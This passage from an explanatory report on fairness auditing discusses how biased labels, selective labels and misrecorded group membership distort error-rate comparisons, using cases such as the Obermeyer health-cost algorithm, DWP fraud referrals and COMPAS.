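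The demographic data often don't exist. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities* lists the time and staff needed to collect them, along with privacy limits, as reasons for the gaps in reporting. Some organisations also worry that holding data on race or health is a legal risk. The AI Act partly addresses this worry by allowing providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards. When people decline to answer, the report should give the number of unknowns, as New York's rules require. Readers will trust the ratios less if they can see that a third of applicants are missing from them.

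The objection about cost is strongest when an audit needs new data. Few companies could afford to test 85,000 men and 85,000 women to check one tuberculosis product, and a rule requiring it would keep useful software from patients. But most of the missing results would cost very little. In the survey by Walston and colleagues, 315 studies reported the number of patients in at least one kind of group but gave no results for it. The researchers had already paid for the images and recorded who the patients were. They only needed to run the same calculation on part of the data and add a confidence interval, which free software can do in seconds.

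Publishing poor results could also become an excuse for them. *One Size Fits None* (2025) recommends that medical models come with a leaflet, like the one in a box of medicine, that lists performance by subgroup and warns about groups that were scarce in the data. It also insists that this disclosure must not replace efforts to improve the model for the groups it serves badly. The risk is real, since DWP published a referral ratio of 49 for its oldest claimants and kept using the model. However, people outside the department could object only because the ratio was published.

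## Biased labels and selected data: errors that intervals do not show

A confidence interval for a group's error rate covers only sampling error. It does not account for mistakes in the labels (the recorded outcomes that an auditor compares with the model's predictions), people whose outcomes nobody recorded, or people listed in the wrong group. Collecting more data with the same problems narrows the interval but does not correct these errors.

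### Health costs in place of health needs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that chooses patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, American health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

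At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its bias came from its label. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, reasoning that sicker people cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

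The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit that used cost as the outcome could therefore have found nothing wrong. A simplified example shows this with two groups of 1,000 patients each and a model that flags 80% of the patients with high costs and nobody else. Many seriously ill people in the second group have low costs because they go without treatment.

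| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 200 |
| Seriously ill with high costs | 160 | 100 |
| Flagged | 128 | 80 |
| False negative rate for high costs | 32/160 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False negative rate for serious illness | 72/200 = 36% | 120/200 = 60% |

The Wilson interval for the second group's false negative rate for high costs is 13% to 29%. Ten times as many patients would narrow it to 18% to 23%, but neither interval shows that the model misses 60% of the group's seriously ill members.

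Selection rates would have been misleading too. Black patients made up 12% of the real sample but 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would have appeared to be at a disadvantage. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

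To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same kind of data and compared the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
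| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The standard errors of those shares are about 0.3 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

The developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

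DWP and the Home Office relied on staff to catch their models' mistakes, but doctors corrected little of the bias here. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores.

The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9), so their records may omit more of their illnesses, and the true gap in health could be larger than the study found.

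### Outcomes recorded only where someone looked

Every patient in the care-management study had a recorded cost, but welfare agencies such as DWP have no reliable label for the claims they never investigate. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising this "selective labels" problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that shows whether they are ill.

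The table shows how selective labels can create a false gap. Staff investigate every flagged claim in both groups, but check far more of the first group's unflagged claims.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged claims, all investigated | 500 | 500 |
| Fraud found among them | 100 | 100 |
| Unflagged claims investigated | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraud found among them | 20 | 2 |
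| Unflagged claims never investigated | 8,500 | 9,400 |
| False negative rate if all of these were honest | 20/120 = 17% | 2/102 = 2% |
| False negative rate if all of these were fraudulent | 99% | 99% |

Staff found fraud in 2% of the unflagged claims they checked in each group. They found more cases in the first group because they checked ten times as many claims there. If the agency treats uninvestigated claims as honest, the model therefore appears to miss a much larger share of fraud in the first group. Newcombe's interval for this gap is 7 to 23 percentage points, so the gap is statistically significant, but the interval does not account for the difference in checking.

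The agency can estimate the true rates only by assuming something about the claims nobody checked. If staff chose which unflagged claims to check at random, about 2% of all 9,500 unflagged claims in each group would be fraudulent, and the false negative rate would be about 66% in both. If staff checked the most suspicious ones, fraud would be rarer among the rest and the false negative rates would be lower. The agency cannot tell from the counts alone which assumption is right.

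*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that measures of disparity that depend on the true outcome are "not identified" without further assumptions, so even unlimited data of the same kind could not determine their values.

Auditors often assume that people with known outcomes are typical of others with the same recorded characteristics. This approach also requires that people of every type have some chance of having their outcome observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives confidence intervals that are valid under these conditions. But a judge deciding whom to release may react to something in court that is not in the records. The people released would then differ from those detained in unrecorded ways, and the data could give only a range of possible error rates.

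### Wrong and missing group labels

More data does not remove the bias caused by errors in recorded group membership. Suppose a model misses 40% of positives in a small group and 20% in a large one, but 30% of the positives recorded in the small group belong to the large one. If these recording mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the small group's measured rate will average 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20%, or 34%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 34% rather than the true 40%.

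When a dataset doesn't record race, auditors sometimes estimate it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) describes a method that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used to check lenders. The method uses census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, assuming that surname and location are independent among people of the same race.

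Even correct probabilities of each person's race may not reveal a model's error rate for each group. If a model missed 30 of 100 positives with similar surnames and addresses, 50 of whom are Black, it could have missed 30 of the 50 Black people, a rate of 60%, or none of them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows more generally that proxies usually cannot determine common measures of disparity, even with census data.

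Missing group labels may matter less for some decisions. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared methods of making a model fairer while hiding race and sex labels from those methods. Hiding the labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. Tomar still used everyone's true group for the evaluation, so the experiment does not show how missing labels would affect published error rates.

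### Gaps to expect from the best possible model

Pfohl and colleagues' warning about relying on equal error rates applies even with perfect labels and complete data. They use causal graphs, in which arrows show what influences what, to work out which gaps to expect from a model that predicts risk as well as the recorded characteristics allow. In some graphs those characteristics affect the outcome, as smoking affects heart disease, while in others the outcome affects the characteristics, as a disease changes an X-ray.

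| Setting | How the groups differ | Calibrated for each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more risk factors, but the same risk factors mean the same risk | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | People with the same recorded risk factors have different risks | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same | Not guaranteed | Yes |
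| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

These results apply to a model that does not use group membership. If the best possible model does use it, it is calibrated for every group in all four settings, but none of the settings guarantees equal error rates. Real disparities, such as poor housing or polluted air, often produce such differences between groups, and an accurate model will reflect them.

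Equal error rates can also come from making a model less accurate. In Tomar's experiments, one method equalised error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it reduced both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 percentage points.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted estimate of how much of a gap between groups a chosen characteristic explains. The two earlier groups of 100 patients illustrate the steps. The first had 50 high-risk patients and a false negative rate of 17%, while the second had 10 high-risk patients and a rate of 64%.

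1. Choose the characteristic to control for, which here is risk.
2. Weight every patient in both groups by the share of patients with the same risk who belong to the second group. The weight is 10/60 for high-risk patients and 90/140 for low-risk ones.
3. Calculate the weighted false negative rate. The 30 high-risk patients who returned count as 5, and the 14 low-risk patients who returned, all of whom the model missed, count as 9. The rate is 9/14, or 64%.
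4. Subtract this from the second group's own rate, which is also 64%.

The difference is zero, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap. A difference that sampling error could not explain would mean that group membership still helped predict the score or the outcome among people with the same risk. Statisticians call this comparison a test of conditional independence. Controlling for the model's own score instead tests whether a given score means the same risk in every group.

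In simulations with 20,000 test records, the method generally behaved as expected from the graphs. Controlling for recorded characteristics removed the differences between groups under covariate shift, and also when the groups were so distinct that those characteristics revealed group membership. On Californian census data, characteristics such as education and occupation explained much of the difference between racial groups in a model that predicted income. They explained less in a model that predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race improved that model's predictions for nearly every group.

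A model can cause a gap between groups even when the adjusted gap is zero. If it underestimates the risk of everyone with a rare illness, and most of these patients belong to one group, controlling for the illness will remove the gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead when a model fits the data poorly. They also compute their confidence intervals as if the weights were known, although the weights are estimates.

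Selection bias is a further problem. In one simulation, a database includes 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only half of those with it in one group and a quarter in the other. If 20% of each group had the outcome, the rates in the database would be 14% and 7%. A model fitted to this database would underestimate risk in both groups, especially the second, but would look well calibrated when tested on the same database.

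The false negative rates measured on that database would still be right, because they are calculated only from ill people, and the database holds a random sample of each group's ill people. If the database also favoured severe cases, which are usually easier to detect, the measured rates would be too low. Pfohl and colleagues warn that without explicit assumptions about how people entered the data, both ordinary group comparisons and their own tests may be invalid.

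### Whether to report group error rates anyway

These problems weaken the case for using equal error rates as a pass mark. A regulator who applied this test could push developers to make a sound model worse, or could approve a biased one because it had equal error rates in predicting the wrong outcome.

Biased labels and selected data are a much weaker argument against publishing the group error rates. The overall figure uses the same labels and the same selected people, so omitting the group rates removes none of these errors. In the health-cost example, the overall false negative rate is 20% when the outcome is high costs and 48% when it is serious illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing groups on a better outcome. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting their weighted estimates alongside ordinary group results.

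Publishing error rates can still do harm if a narrow interval makes a wrong figure look trustworthy. Auditors should therefore say what the label measures, how many people have no label, who decided which cases to check and where the group data came from.

### Estimating how much the labels matter

The easiest check is to repeat the audit with another label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues compared. If a gap appears with one label but not the other, the auditor has to decide which label better matches the model's purpose.

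Clinicians can also review the full notes of a random sample from each group, including patients the model did not flag. Because this is slow, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) develops a method that combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled records, and tests it in simulations with 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records.

Some outcomes cannot be checked in any notes. When doctors predict recovery from neurological injury, their treatment decisions affect which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to the other patients, but these may share the biases of the original decisions. For fraud, random checks such as DWP's control-group referrals are better because they provide data instead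 of relying on an assumption.

When no better label exists, an auditor can calculate how much plausible label errors would change the result. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, does this for a rapid COVID-19 test that had missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory PCR test. PCR misses some infections too. If it misses 10 of every 100, the rapid test missed about 14 of the 90 that PCR found and at most all of the other 10, so its true false negative rate could be as high as 23.9%. Because few people tested positive on the rapid test but negative by PCR, the lowest rate consistent with the data is 20%, which is still well above the published figure.

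*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives similar bounds for COMPAS, where the label error is reoffending that never led to an arrest. For white defendants to have really reoffended as often as Black defendants, about 12% of the white defendants, or 294 people, would have to have reoffended without being arrested. The false negative rate for white defendants would then depend on how many of these 294 people COMPAS had flagged.

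- If it had flagged all of them, it missed 461 of 1,260 reoffenders, or 37%.
- If it had flagged none of them, it missed 755 of 1,260, or 60%.

An auditor can add sampling error by calculating a Wilson interval for each bound and keeping the outer limits.

| What the range allows for | False negative rate for white defendants |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 45% to 51% |
| Uncaught reoffending only | 37% to 60% |
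| Both | 34% to 63% |

The interval for Black defendants is 26% to 30%, so COMPAS would still have missed a larger share of white reoffenders. This assumes that police caught every Black defendant who reoffended, a simplification that Fogliato and colleagues make in their main analysis. If another 5% of Black defendants had reoffended without being caught, and COMPAS had flagged none of them, it would have missed 34% of Black reoffenders, and the true share missed could be the same in both groups.

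Label error affects some measures more than others. With the same 294 uncaught reoffenders, the PPV for white defendants could be anywhere from 59% to 94%, compared with 63% for Black defendants. But the false negative rate would not change if COMPAS had flagged uncaught reoffenders as often as those who were caught. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) likewise finds that, under certain assumptions about the errors, some true error rates can be recovered from the COMPAS data however common the errors are.

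A non-significant result can depend on very few people. COMPAS passed a test of whether each score meant the same risk of rearrest for Black and white defendants (P = 0.49). Fogliato and colleagues calculate that it would have failed the same test for reoffending if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught. Conversely, a score they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records clearly failed the test for rearrest, but could have passed it for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.
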